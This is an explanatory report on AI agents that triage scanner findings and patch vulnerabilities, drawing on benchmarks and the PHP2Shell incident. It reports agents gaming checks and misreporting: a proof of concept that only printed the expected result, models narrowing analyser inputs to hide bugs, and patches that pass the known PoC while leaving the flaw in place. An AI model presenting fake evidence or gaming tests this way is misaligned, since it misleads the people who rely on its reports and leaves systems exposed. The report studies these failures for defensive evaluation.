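Static analysis tools look for bugs in source code without running it, and they produce many false alarms. Language models can filter out some of these, but they also discard real bugs. Li and colleagues collected 200 warnings about Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs.

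The team's own system, EVIDENT, discarded no real bugs. The filters that discarded real bugs were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they removed more of the 160 false alarms. Accuracy gives the same weight to a false alarm left in the queue as to a discarded real bug.

In EVIDENT, the language model writes a small C program that sets up the code around the warning and leaves the attacker's numeric inputs free to take any value their type allows. A conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model, then determines whether the error can occur for any of those values. Before accepting the result, EVIDENT checks that the model's program hasn't narrowed the inputs or bypassed the suspicious code. In the audio driver example, a model might limit the user's input to values from 0 to 16, which would hide the bug from the analyser.

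EVIDENT discards a warning only if the small program passes these checks and the analyser rules out the error. It removed 102 of the 160 false alarms with GPT-5.5, and between 78 and 102 with the other three models. Even with no misses among 40 bugs, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. The checks don't prove that the small program preserves every way of triggering the bug. The method has only been tried on memory and integer errors in kernel drivers.

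### What these error rates would mean for 1,000 findings

The number of mistakes at the invented firm depends on its base rate, the share of its 1,000 findings that are truly affected. VEX-Bench's base rate of 29.3% may not apply, because its cases come from code changes in which developers had updated a library and mentioned a CVE, rather than from a random sample of scanner findings. The table therefore also shows a base rate of 10%. It assumes that the two models would have the same error rates at the firm as on VEX-Bench.

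| Base rate | Model | Affected findings closed | False alarms | Share of closed findings that are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | GPT-5.5 | 80 | 27 | 10.5% |
| 29.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 80 | 5.4% |
| 10% | GPT-5.5 | 27 | 34 | 3.1% |
| 10% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 102 | 1.5% |

A lower base rate favors GPT-5.5 because there are fewer affected findings to miss and more unaffected ones that could cause false alarms. If 10% of findings are affected, Opus is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 1.2 times at VEX-Bench's base rate.

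### When to close a finding

Let *p* be the probability that a finding is affected, *C* the cost of patching it, and *L* the expected loss from leaving an exploitable flaw unpatched. Patching costs *C* whether or not the flaw is exploitable. Closing the finding costs nothing if the flaw is not exploitable and *L* if it is, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. The firm should close the finding only if:

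*p* × *L* < *C*, or *p* < *C* / *L*

The loss *L* has to include the chance that an attacker will actually use the flaw. Suppose a break-in would cost the firm $1,000,000 and the chance of one through this flaw is 2%. Then *L* is $20,000. If the patch costs $400 in labour and downtime, the threshold is:

400 / 20,000 = 0.02, or 2%

At VEX-Bench's base rate, neither model's "not affected" verdicts meet this standard, because 10.5% of the findings GPT-5.5 closes and 5.4% of those Opus closes would actually be affected. At a base rate of 10%, Opus's verdicts would meet the standard, because 1.5% of its closed findings would be affected. A firm that doesn't know its base rate therefore can't tell whether Opus's verdicts meet the standard.

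The right threshold depends on the finding. If the flaw is on the internet-facing order server and attackers have a working exploit, the chance of a break-in might be 20% instead of 2%, which lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.2%. If the patch would take the order system offline for an evening and cost $4,000, the original 2% threshold rises to 20%. The rule also covers only patching now or closing the finding, but the firm could leave it open and patch later.

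### Why misses go unnoticed

People are more likely to notice a false alarm than a miss, because a false alarm creates work for someone. An engineer preparing to patch the order server may discover that it never calls the faulty function, and complain about the agent. When the agent wrongly dismisses a flaw, nobody is asked to fix it, so nobody has a reason to check the verdict.

The firm may learn of a miss only when an attacker exploits the flaw, and attackers exploit few flaws. If they exploited the 80 missed findings at the 1.4% rate that VulnCheck's 2026 totals imply, the firm would hear about roughly one. An agent that wrongly closes 80 findings could therefore look reliable for a long time. Engineers' complaints are also a misleading measure of quality, because engineers complain only about false alarms. A firm that adjusts its agent until the complaints stop may make it miss more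 flaws.

### Re-reviewing a sample of closed findings

The firm can estimate how many flaws the agent misses by having an analyst reassess a random sample of closed findings. With GPT-5.5 and a base rate of 29.3%, the agent would close about 760 findings, 80 of them wrongly. Checking 150 of the closed findings at half an hour each would take the analyst 75 hours, compared with 380 hours for all of them.

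The sample would turn up only about 16 of the 80 mistakes, so it is better for measuring the error rate than for correcting the mistakes. If the analyst found no mistakes in 150 closed findings, the firm could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% were affected. To show that the rate was below 1%, it would need about 300 reviews with no mistakes. Both figures assume that the analyst is always right, but the disagreements among VEX-Bench's annotators suggest that analysts sometimes get these verdicts wrong.

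Having a second agent check a verdict costs less than having an analyst do it, but the second agent can repeat the first one's mistake. Barsch and colleagues had judge agents review the first agent's claims and a log of its actions, without access to the source code. Nine assessments had used the wrong version, and all 28 of the judges' reports on them rated the verdict as correct. Judges did help in other cases, and Qwen 3.8's recall on exploitable cases rose from 57% to 80% after feedback from a panel of four.

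### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

An agent that has to choose between "affected" and "not affected" will sometimes guess. VEX-Bench's instructions allowed the answer "uncertain", but Shi and colleagues scored it as a failure. Tuning an agent to maximise such a score would discourage it from answering "uncertain" when the evidence is unclear.

A verdict of "unknown" protects the firm only if the finding stays open. EVIDENT, for example, keeps any warning it can't resolve. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes an alert filter that likewise keeps the whole batch of findings if the call to the language model fails, times out or returns malformed output.

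Results from Barsch and colleagues suggest that agents' doubts are informative. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on affected and unaffected cases. Balanced accuracy rose for all eight models working alone when the team excluded "potentially affected" answers instead of counting them as affected. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 60% to 80%.

Counting the uncertain answers as "not affected" also raised balanced accuracy for all eight. This doesn't justify closing those findings, because balanced accuracy doesn't measure how much a miss would harm the firm.

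But people have to assess any findings the agent leaves undecided. If it answered "unknown" for 300 of the firm's 1,000 findings, an analyst would need another 150 hours to assess them.

### Trying to exploit the flaw

If an exploit works on a faithful copy of the order server, the flaw is exploitable there, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three agents on 80 web vulnerabilities that the researchers had already reproduced, so the agents' failures couldn't mean that the flaws were absent. The agents did reasonably well on simple library flaws but consistently failed on services with several components. Sometimes the exploit code ran without triggering the flaw because the environment was complex or the agent couldn't log in. When the agents had incomplete login details,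 performance fell by more than 33%.

Two exploitation systems can also fail on different flaws. FORGE (Shaikh, 2026) writes a small application around the vulnerable package and attacks that. It triggered 182 of 287 flaws that an earlier system, CVE-Genie, had failed to reproduce in the original projects, but it failed on 89 of 316 flaws that CVE-Genie had reproduced. Shaikh warns that a failed attempt may only mean that the small application never ran the vulnerable code. An attack that succeeds might still fail on a real server, because these applications lack the logins and firewalls that might stop it.

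Agents can also present weak or false proof of success. In the sample that Barsch and colleagues reviewed, agents wrote 18 proofs of concept, but only one ran against the actual application and triggered the flaw. Another just printed the result it was supposed to demonstrate. A person should check what a proof of concept does before relying on it.

A failed attempt does lower the probability that a finding is affected. Suppose the probability is 10% beforehand, and the agent succeeds against 60% of flaws that are truly exploitable and never reports a false success. After a failed attempt, the probability is:

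(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.043, or about 4.3%

This 4.3% is still above the 2% threshold in the earlier example. One failed attempt would bring the estimate below 2% only if the agent normally succeeded against at least about 82% of exploitable flaws. The true figure may also be higher than 4.3%, because an agent that has misunderstood how the order program uses the library is likely to build its exploit on the same misunderstanding.

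## Exploitability verdicts that go out of date

A failed attack on the order server is evidence only about the techniques available that day. A well-reasoned "not affected" verdict can become unsafe to rely on months later, even if nobody changes the server, because attackers keep learning new techniques.

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a recent example. In 2024 a developer working on it noticed signs of a memory fault, but nobody knew how to exploit it. In October 2026 the maintainers issued emergency fixes for the same fault. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix right away.

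### How a sound verdict becomes unsafe

**Attackers learn a new technique.** Earlier in 2026 the security firm Calif used frontier models to find a flaw in a PHP function that rebuilds data structures from text. *MAD Bugs* describes how Calif's researchers first wrote an exploit that worked only for someone already running code on the server, then turned it into a remote exploit that takes about 2,000 web requests. If a company had dismissed the flaw because outsiders couldn't use it, that reason no longer held once the remote exploit existed.

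**Someone publishes a proof of concept.** The flaw stays the same, but exploiting it takes less skill. For a PHP flaw with a CVSS score of 9.2 on the invented firm's order server, Czarniak's formula gives 68.4 while exploitation is theoretical and highly complex, 88.4 once a proof of concept exists, and 98.4 once relevant attackers are exploiting the flaw. The proof of concept has to work, though. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that many of those circulating for PHP were "clearly AI-generated" by people who lacked the expertise to make them work (ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). An agent that only searches for published exploit code would raise the score too early.

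**The configuration changes.** PHP's Windows builds contained a vulnerable copy of the Brotli library that an attacker could reach only if automatic decompression was on. Automatic decompression is off by default, but the PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) warns that applications and the libraries they use can turn it on. A software update could therefore make a "not affected" verdict wrong even if nobody edits the server's settings.

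**A second flaw can make a dismissed one exploitable.** Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes a campaign in which attackers combined the PHP flaw with another, called Fragnesia, to gain kernel-level access to 25 servers. Suppose the invented firm had dismissed a kernel flaw because only its own staff could run programs on the order server. That reason would no longer hold if a PHP flaw let outsiders run code there. An agent that assesses one CVE at a time, as in VEX-Bench, could easily miss the connection.

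### What PHP's developers judged in 2024

PHP2Shell is the researchers' name for two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-109618, occurs when PHP reaches its memory limit while building a piece of data. PHP jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who controls the leftover bytes can use this to run commands. In the second, CVE-2026-109619, PHP keeps using internal data after releasing the memory that held it. A later request to the same process can trigger the error.

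The 2024 judgement concerned the first flaw. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a Japanese account of the maintainers' post-mortem, a contracted core developer noticed the out-of-memory problem while fixing issues from an external security audit. The audit was probably the two-month review by the security firm Quarkslab. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that a limited budget had narrowed that review's scope.

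The developers had signs of a fault but no confirmed attack path, so they prioritized problems they understood better. Nothing in the account suggests that they showed the fault to be unexploitable. Its exploitability was unknown on the evidence, but by putting it off they in effect treated it as harmless.

The uncertain exploitability was only part of the reason for the delay. Every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs, risked letting attackers knock servers offline, or required changes to third-party extensions. The team wanted consensus but couldn't reach it. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that work "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months" and that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The Foundation has since called the delay a structural failure and is changing its procedures to allow majority votes and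 involve its leadership earlier (@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*).

A correct verdict in 2024 would have added urgency but might not have led to a quick fix. The fix took ten weeks even after the flaw became the team's top priority in August 2026.

### How researchers found an attack

PHP's developers noticed the fault in 2024 but had no confirmed way to exploit it for two years. Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code remotely through the fault. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security firm Wiz found another route on 24 August, and OpenAI added one on 18 September.

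Wiz's researchers credit AI for much of the change. They told Help Net Security that the flaws had existed for decades, but proving them exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do. Daniel Card, a consultant at Xservus, told ITPro that a model helped Calif but a person decided where to look.

Accounts differ on which models mattered. Tom's Hardware credits GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery but dates the discovery to October, two months after the first reports. @IT lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red among the tools used in the investigation. It also says that people assessed the reports and decided on the fixes.

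People also made the 2024 judgement, so the case provides no error rate for agents. It does show the weakness of closing a finding because nobody knows of an attack, which applies equally to people and agents. An agent might have reassessed the fault sooner, since repeating an assessment takes little effort. But it might also have taken the developers' low priority as evidence that the fault was harmless.

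@IT suggests that there may no longer be any vulnerability that is safe to leave unfixed. PHP's maintainers could hardly act on that, and still have to choose what to fix first. Since July 2026 they have published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### The leak and the first attacks

The maintainers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, after giving Linux distributions and other suppliers time to prepare, but the plan failed over two days. The times in the table come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* and Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and the date of the KEV listing is inferred from IPinfo.

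| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's cloud division, AWS, records an exploitation attempt on its decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier with early access to the patches, releases fixed images |
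| 21 October, about 08:30 | The monitoring firm ELLIO sees its first scanning for PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day ahead of the original plan |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |

Some of the leaks were innocent. A consultant who posted the CVE numbers on Hacker News apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's co-founder defended the early release, saying he had consulted several researchers and notified the group immediately afterwards.

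The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could analyse Chainguard's images before most users had a fix. ELLIO saw scanning about 50 minutes after the images appeared, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

The attempt AWS recorded came before any of these leaks, but Tom's Hardware notes that Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, said nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts could be true if AWS identified the attempt only afterwards. An attempt on a decoy server is also not necessarily a successful attack.

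### Whether the threat was overblown

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Card said that these mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and that he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation. Howard Hughes of the assurance firm LRQA said that exploitation is technically difficult because the attacker needs to know how the target's particular build of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to find out remotely without crashing the process.

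Attackers overcame that obstacle at least once. A researcher's decoy server running PHP 8.4.26 recorded intruders obtaining a dump of the server's memory and then using it to run a command. A second researcher confirmed the finding, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. The known damage had also grown by 19 November. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security firm Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

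The number of confirmed break-ins is a poor measure of the original danger. Many organisations patched quickly, blocked suspicious requests or took their sites offline, which probably prevented some attacks. Other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Japan's incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, warned that finding no traces of an attack doesn't rule one out (@IT). The number of attempts, which runs into the millions, is no better, because most may have failed.

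Even if the sceptics are right about the numbers, patching was worthwhile for most firms. With the earlier figures of $1,000,000 for a break-in and $400 for a patch, patching an affected server pays off when the chance of a break-in that the patch would prevent is above:

400 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The sceptics have a stronger case against shutting down whole websites, which can cost far more than installing a patch.

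### Why version checks misled defenders

Many teams struggled to tell whether their servers were safe. Beek told ITPro that external scans gave "misleading answers in both directions".

A patched server can look vulnerable because a distribution may fix PHP without changing its version number. An agent that relies on that number might try to patch the server again.

The opposite mistake, closing a finding while the server is still vulnerable, is more dangerous. The command `php -v` reports the version of PHP used on the command line, but Hacktron warns that the web server may use a different build. The PHP worker processes that handle web requests also keep running the old code after an update until someone restarts them. The guide from Pentest-Tools.com recommends a restart but also tells readers to run `php -v` to confirm which version is serving requests. An agent that followed this advice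 could close the finding too early.

Tom's Hardware cites figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that 62% of PHP servers hid their version from outside scanners. Censys's count of vulnerable installations fell from about 45.7 million to 29 million, but some of the drop may be due to administrators hiding the version number instead of patching.

An agent also has to know where PHP is installed. Some firewalls and storage devices include it, so a search limited to the firm's 10,000 servers would miss those devices. On each server, the agent should compare the installed package with the distribution's own advisory and confirm that every PHP worker process has restarted since the update.

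A patch doesn't undo an earlier break-in. Hughes pointed out that attackers could have stolen passwords and session tokens from memory without gaining full control of the server. Hacktron recommends reviewing activity going back to at least 17 October. Someone still has to do that review even if the agent closes the ticket as soon as the patch is in place.

### What EPSS and the KEV catalogue can signal

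An agent can use EPSS and the KEV catalogue to notice when a flaw becomes more dangerous, but both cover only flaws with CVE identifiers. The PHP fault had no public identifier in 2024, so neither could have flagged it. The firm would have had no finding to reopen, and only people who knew about the fault could have reassessed it.

A KEV listing is strong evidence that a flaw needs attention, but because it requires known exploitation, it usually comes after the first attacks. PHP2Shell entered the catalogue nine days after the attempt AWS recorded. Pentest-Tools.com noted that PHP2Shell was still not in the catalogue on 22 October, the day after the fixes came out, although Cloudflare and others had already reported exploitation. An agent would have been wrong to take the missing listing as a sign that the flaw was not being exploited, and would have lost several days by waiting for it to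 appear.

As a forecast, EPSS can give an earlier warning, and FIRST updates the scores daily. But a score covers exploitation anywhere in the world and only within 30 days, whereas a closed finding may stay closed for years. Suppose a flaw has an EPSS probability of 2%, and the probability stays the same in each of the next twelve 30-day periods. If the periods are independent, the chance that someone exploits it in at least one of them is:

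1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215, or about 22%

A real score could rise or fall during that time. The calculation shows why an agent shouldn't permanently close a finding based on one low score. It can postpone work based on the score, as long as it keeps checking.

### When to reopen a closed finding

An agent can reopen a closed finding at the right time only if the finding records why it was closed. "Not affected" alone is too vague. The record for the order server might read "not affected because automatic decompression is off", with the software version, the evidence and the date. The agent can then monitor that setting and reopen the finding if it changes.

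| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a working exploit, or a new technique against the same component | Whether the attack that the verdict ruled out is now possible |
| CISA lists the flaw, its EPSS score rises sharply, or a credible source reports attacks | How urgent the repair is, and whether attackers have already got in |
| The firm changes a setting, a network route or the code that calls the component | Whether the stated reason for closure still holds |
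| Another flaw appears on the same machine or on one connected to it | Whether an attacker could combine the two |
| The vendor corrects its list of affected versions or withdraws a fix | Whether the installed version is vulnerable after all |
| The verdict reaches its expiry date, or a much stronger model becomes available | The whole chain, starting from the original evidence |

The expiry date matters because the other events may come too late. In the PHP case, Calif's earlier exploit was a public sign that attacks on PHP's memory handling were improving, but no attack path through the 2024 fault was known until the August reports.

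Rechecking every closed finding can be cheap. At VEX-Bench's base rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would close about 660 of the invented firm's 1,000 findings. Rerunning it on those 660 at $0.60 each would cost about $400, plus the analysts' time for any it reopened. A recheck is more useful with a newer model or new information. A verdict based only on the lack of a known attack should expire sooner than one based on the component's absence from the machine.

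## Patches that leave the flaw in place or break the program

AI agents are good at writing patches that stop an attack they can run and study. In a September 2026 benchmark, the most successful agent stopped the known attack in 97% of cases. However, about four in ten of those patches let related attacks through or kept the program from working as it should.

### What makes a patch correct

A correct patch meets three conditions:

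1. It removes the root cause, so that no input can trigger the flaw.
2. It preserves the program's intended behaviour.
3. It adds no new weakness.

*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), a survey of the field, gives almost the same definition but requires a patch to preserve the program's original behaviour. The difference matters when the flaw makes the program produce wrong results, because a correct patch must change those results.

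A patch that violates the first condition is incomplete. One that violates the second or third is a regressive patch, meaning it breaks behaviour that worked before or opens a new weakness. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describe AI-written patches of each kind.

| Condition violated | What the agent did | Source |
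|---|---|---|
| Removes the root cause | In the chemistry library RDKit, it enlarged the one array that the known attack overflowed. Other inputs carried the same bad values into other arrays. | Shen and colleagues |
| Preserves intended behaviour | In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, it deleted the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections. | Shen and colleagues |
| Adds no new weakness | In systemd, which manages services on Linux, it removed a call that frees memory, so the program leaked memory. | Zhang and colleagues |

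Automated repair systems usually compile the patched program, rerun the PoC and run the project's existing tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes these checks "plausible" because it may still be wrong. The PoC tests only one input, and the existing tests may not cover the code around the flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches can pass the same checks even if only one removes the root cause.

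Developers who fix a bug often also write a test to check that the program behaves as intended on inputs close to the one that failed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses such tests to judge patches. These tests work well for flaws that have already been fixed, but an unfixed flaw doesn't normally have one.

### A crash far from its cause

CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, shows how a plausible patch can miss the fault. mruby is a compact version of the Ruby programming language that compiles a program into bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine have to follow the same rule for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, and packs them all into an array in a single slot if there are 15 or more.

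In some assignments, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two slots in addition to the ordinary arguments. The compiler therefore has to start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, because 13 + 2 = 15, but it mistakenly started at 14. With exactly 13, it left the arguments unpacked, but the virtual machine counted 15 and treated the first argument as an array containing all of them. The virtual machine then read memory it shouldn't have and crashed.

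mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead edited the virtual machine, adding a check at the crash site that the first argument really is an array. The reported crash stopped, but the compiler kept producing bad bytecode.

The agent also guarded only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the same memory error. If the first argument is an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the full argument list, and the program calculates a wrong result without reporting an error.

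Agents often patch the code where the program crashed. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 patching tasks. Codex changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions the program was executing when it crashed, in 81% of its patches. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the crash stack. Even for those 92, 64% of Codex's patches changed a crash-stack function and still stopped the PoC.

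### How PatchBench checks a patch

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 open-source projects written in C and C++. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose real fix lies outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find where to fix the flaw just by following the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They prepared a reference patch by hand for each task, because some of the developers' original fixes were wrong or included unrelated changes.

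The agent gets the source code, the PoC, the crash report and the tools to compile and run the program. It has no web access and can normally spend up to $5 per task.

The team needed many more inputs than the original PoC to judge the patches, so it used two fuzzers, which are programs that generate many inputs, typically by altering existing ones. One stayed close to the original PoC's path through the program, while the other explored more widely. Each ran for ten minutes. The focused fuzzer found a median of 33 new PoCs per flaw, and the broader one found 4.

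Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference-patched one became the attack set. Inputs that caused no error in either became the harmless set. A patch solved the task if it passed four checks:

1. No input in the attack set triggers an error in a sanitizer, a tool that detects faults such as reading past the end of an array.
2. No input in the harmless set triggers a sanitizer error, which would suggest that the patch had added a new flaw.
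3. On harmless inputs, the program produces the same output as the reference-patched version. Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a file or the result of a function call.
4. The program passes every unit test that the reference-patched version passes.

### How 11 agents did

Shen and colleagues tested general coding agents and the top three systems from AIxCC, a US government competition in automated vulnerability repair. In the table, "attack set" is the first check and "behaviour" covers the other three. The last column, calculated from the reported percentages, shows how many of the patches that stopped the original PoC failed at least one check.

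| Agent | Stopped original PoC | Passed attack set | Passed behaviour | Solved | Wrong among patches that stopped the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis (AIxCC) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 47% |
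| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Buttercup (AIxCC) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% | 46% |
| RoboDuck (AIxCC) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 36% |

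On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so a test that used only the PoC would have overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. It would also have scored OpenHands with GPT-5 far above OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though the GPT-5 agent solved slightly fewer tasks.

The last column matters more than the number solved to a firm deciding whether to trust a patch that stops the PoC. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, partly because it often ended a run without a patch, but the patches it produced were wrong about as often as the best agents' patches. A missing patch is less dangerous than a wrong one because it leaves the finding open.

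When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's share of solved tasks rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

Even among Codex patches that passed all four checks, the team's manual review found that 7.1% left the root cause partly in place. Combining this result with the test scores shows how much each check adds. The figures cover Codex's 213 tasks and count as correct only the 117 patches that also passed the manual review.

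| Checks passed | Codex patches left | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoC | 207 | 57% |
| Whole attack set | 174 | 67% |
| Attack set, unit tests and no new sanitizer errors | 144 | 81% |
| All of these and the output comparison | 126 | 93% |

These percentages probably overstate how often agents' patches fail on ordinary flaws. PatchBench contains only flaws that the developers fixed outside the crash stack, which are harder to patch. Only 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench are of this type. The tested models were also not the newest. The table is better evidence about the checks than about how often a current agent's patches fail.

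### Where the patches went wrong

The most common mistake was a local check that blocked the known attack but not others. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed validation, and for a similar share of Claude Code's and Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures. The array in RDKit is an example.

Other patches stopped the attacks but made the program behave incorrectly. In the 3D-model library assimp, a loop skipped invalid faces of a model without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that the program rejected valid inputs.

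New memory errors were rare. On average, 95.7% of patches triggered no sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, while 75.5% produced the right output and 79.9% passed the unit tests. But a sanitizer detects only certain kinds of fault, and wouldn't flag a patch that removed a password check, for instance.

### Patches that match the developers' fix

Public vulnerabilities usually have public fixes, which may be in a model's training data. The model could then pass a benchmark by reproducing those fixes from memory, but that wouldn't help it patch a new flaw in the invented firm's own code.

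To look for this, Shen and colleagues built DiffBLEU, a measure of how closely an agent's patch resembles the developers' patch:

Similarity = 0.3 × token match + 0.3 × weighted token match + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

The token matches compare the added and deleted code, ignoring comments and differences in literal text. The weighted version counts programming keywords more heavily. The other two terms compare the structure of the surrounding code and how values move through it. The team treated any patch with a similarity above 0.75 as memorised.

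On SEC-bench, about 25% of agents' patches exceeded that threshold, compared with about 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code, without the rest of the project or any way to run it. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix. In one case, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers had, with a slightly different error message.

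But similarity doesn't prove memorisation. Some flaws have one obvious fix, and an agent that can read the whole project and test its work is more likely to find it. The team checked DiffBLEU against people's judgements of whether two patches were similar, not against evidence that the model had seen the original patch. The 25% could include many fixes that the agents worked out themselves.

On PatchBench, the share fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents measured. Rewriting the code made copying harder, but the tasks were also harder, and about 40% of the patches had a similarity of 0, meaning they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. The near-zero rate shows that copying doesn't explain the successes on PatchBench, but it doesn't establish how much of the similarity on SEC-bench was due to copying.

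### What expert reviewers found in AIxCC patches

AIxCC tested whether automated systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on projects that contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the competition. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same vulnerabilities, with PoCs, to two baseline agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. MultiRetrieval is a simple agent that searches the code and drafts a patch, and it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

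The researchers compiled the patched programs, reran the PoCs and ran functional tests. Two experts then cross-checked the patches that passed. They found semantic errors in 20 of 53 cases for Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (45.6%). Each case appears to be a vulnerability rather than a single patch, since Claude Code's 33 remaining cases match the number of vulnerabilities the researchers reported it repaired. An agent could submit up to nine patches per vulnerability, so the error rate per patch may be different.

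Some of the errors would be hard to detect with a crash test. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled neighbouring pixels during colour conversion. In Apache Commons Compress, a patch was supposed to stop files in an archive from escaping the extraction folder. It rewrote relative links as absolute paths, although it only needed to check where the links led.

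The best-known competition systems made fewer errors. Atlantis, the winner, had 6 of its 37 patches marked wrong (16%), and Buttercup, the runner-up, had 5 of 24 (21%). Artiphishell had no errors in 11 patches, but a sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 24%. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had error rates of 68% and 77%, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two projects.

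The competition systems' rates come from the official scoring and the baseline rates from the later expert review, so the gap between 16–21% and 38–46% doesn't measure how much better the competition systems were.

### Patches from a single prompt

A model that can't run the program does much worse. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, asked a Gemini Flash model to repair 64 known Java vulnerabilities, five times each. (The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in some places and 3.0 in others.) Each prompt contained the type of flaw and the vulnerable code, and the model had one chance to return corrected code.

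| Outcome | Patches (of 319) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, and all tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Still insecure, and at least one test fails | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Still insecure, but all tests pass | 33 | 10.3% |
| Secure, but at least one test fails | 1 | 0.3% |

The 33 insecure patches that passed every functional test are the most dangerous, because a firm that ran only those tests would install them. They make up 10.3% of all patches but 29% of the 112 that passed the tests. The risk also depends on the type of flaw, and 35% of patches for permission errors kept the program working but left it insecure.

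Most of the 164 patches that failed on both counts must have broken only a small part of the program, if anything important at all. One failed test was enough to put a patch in that group, and three-quarters of all 319 patches passed at least 96.8% of the tests.

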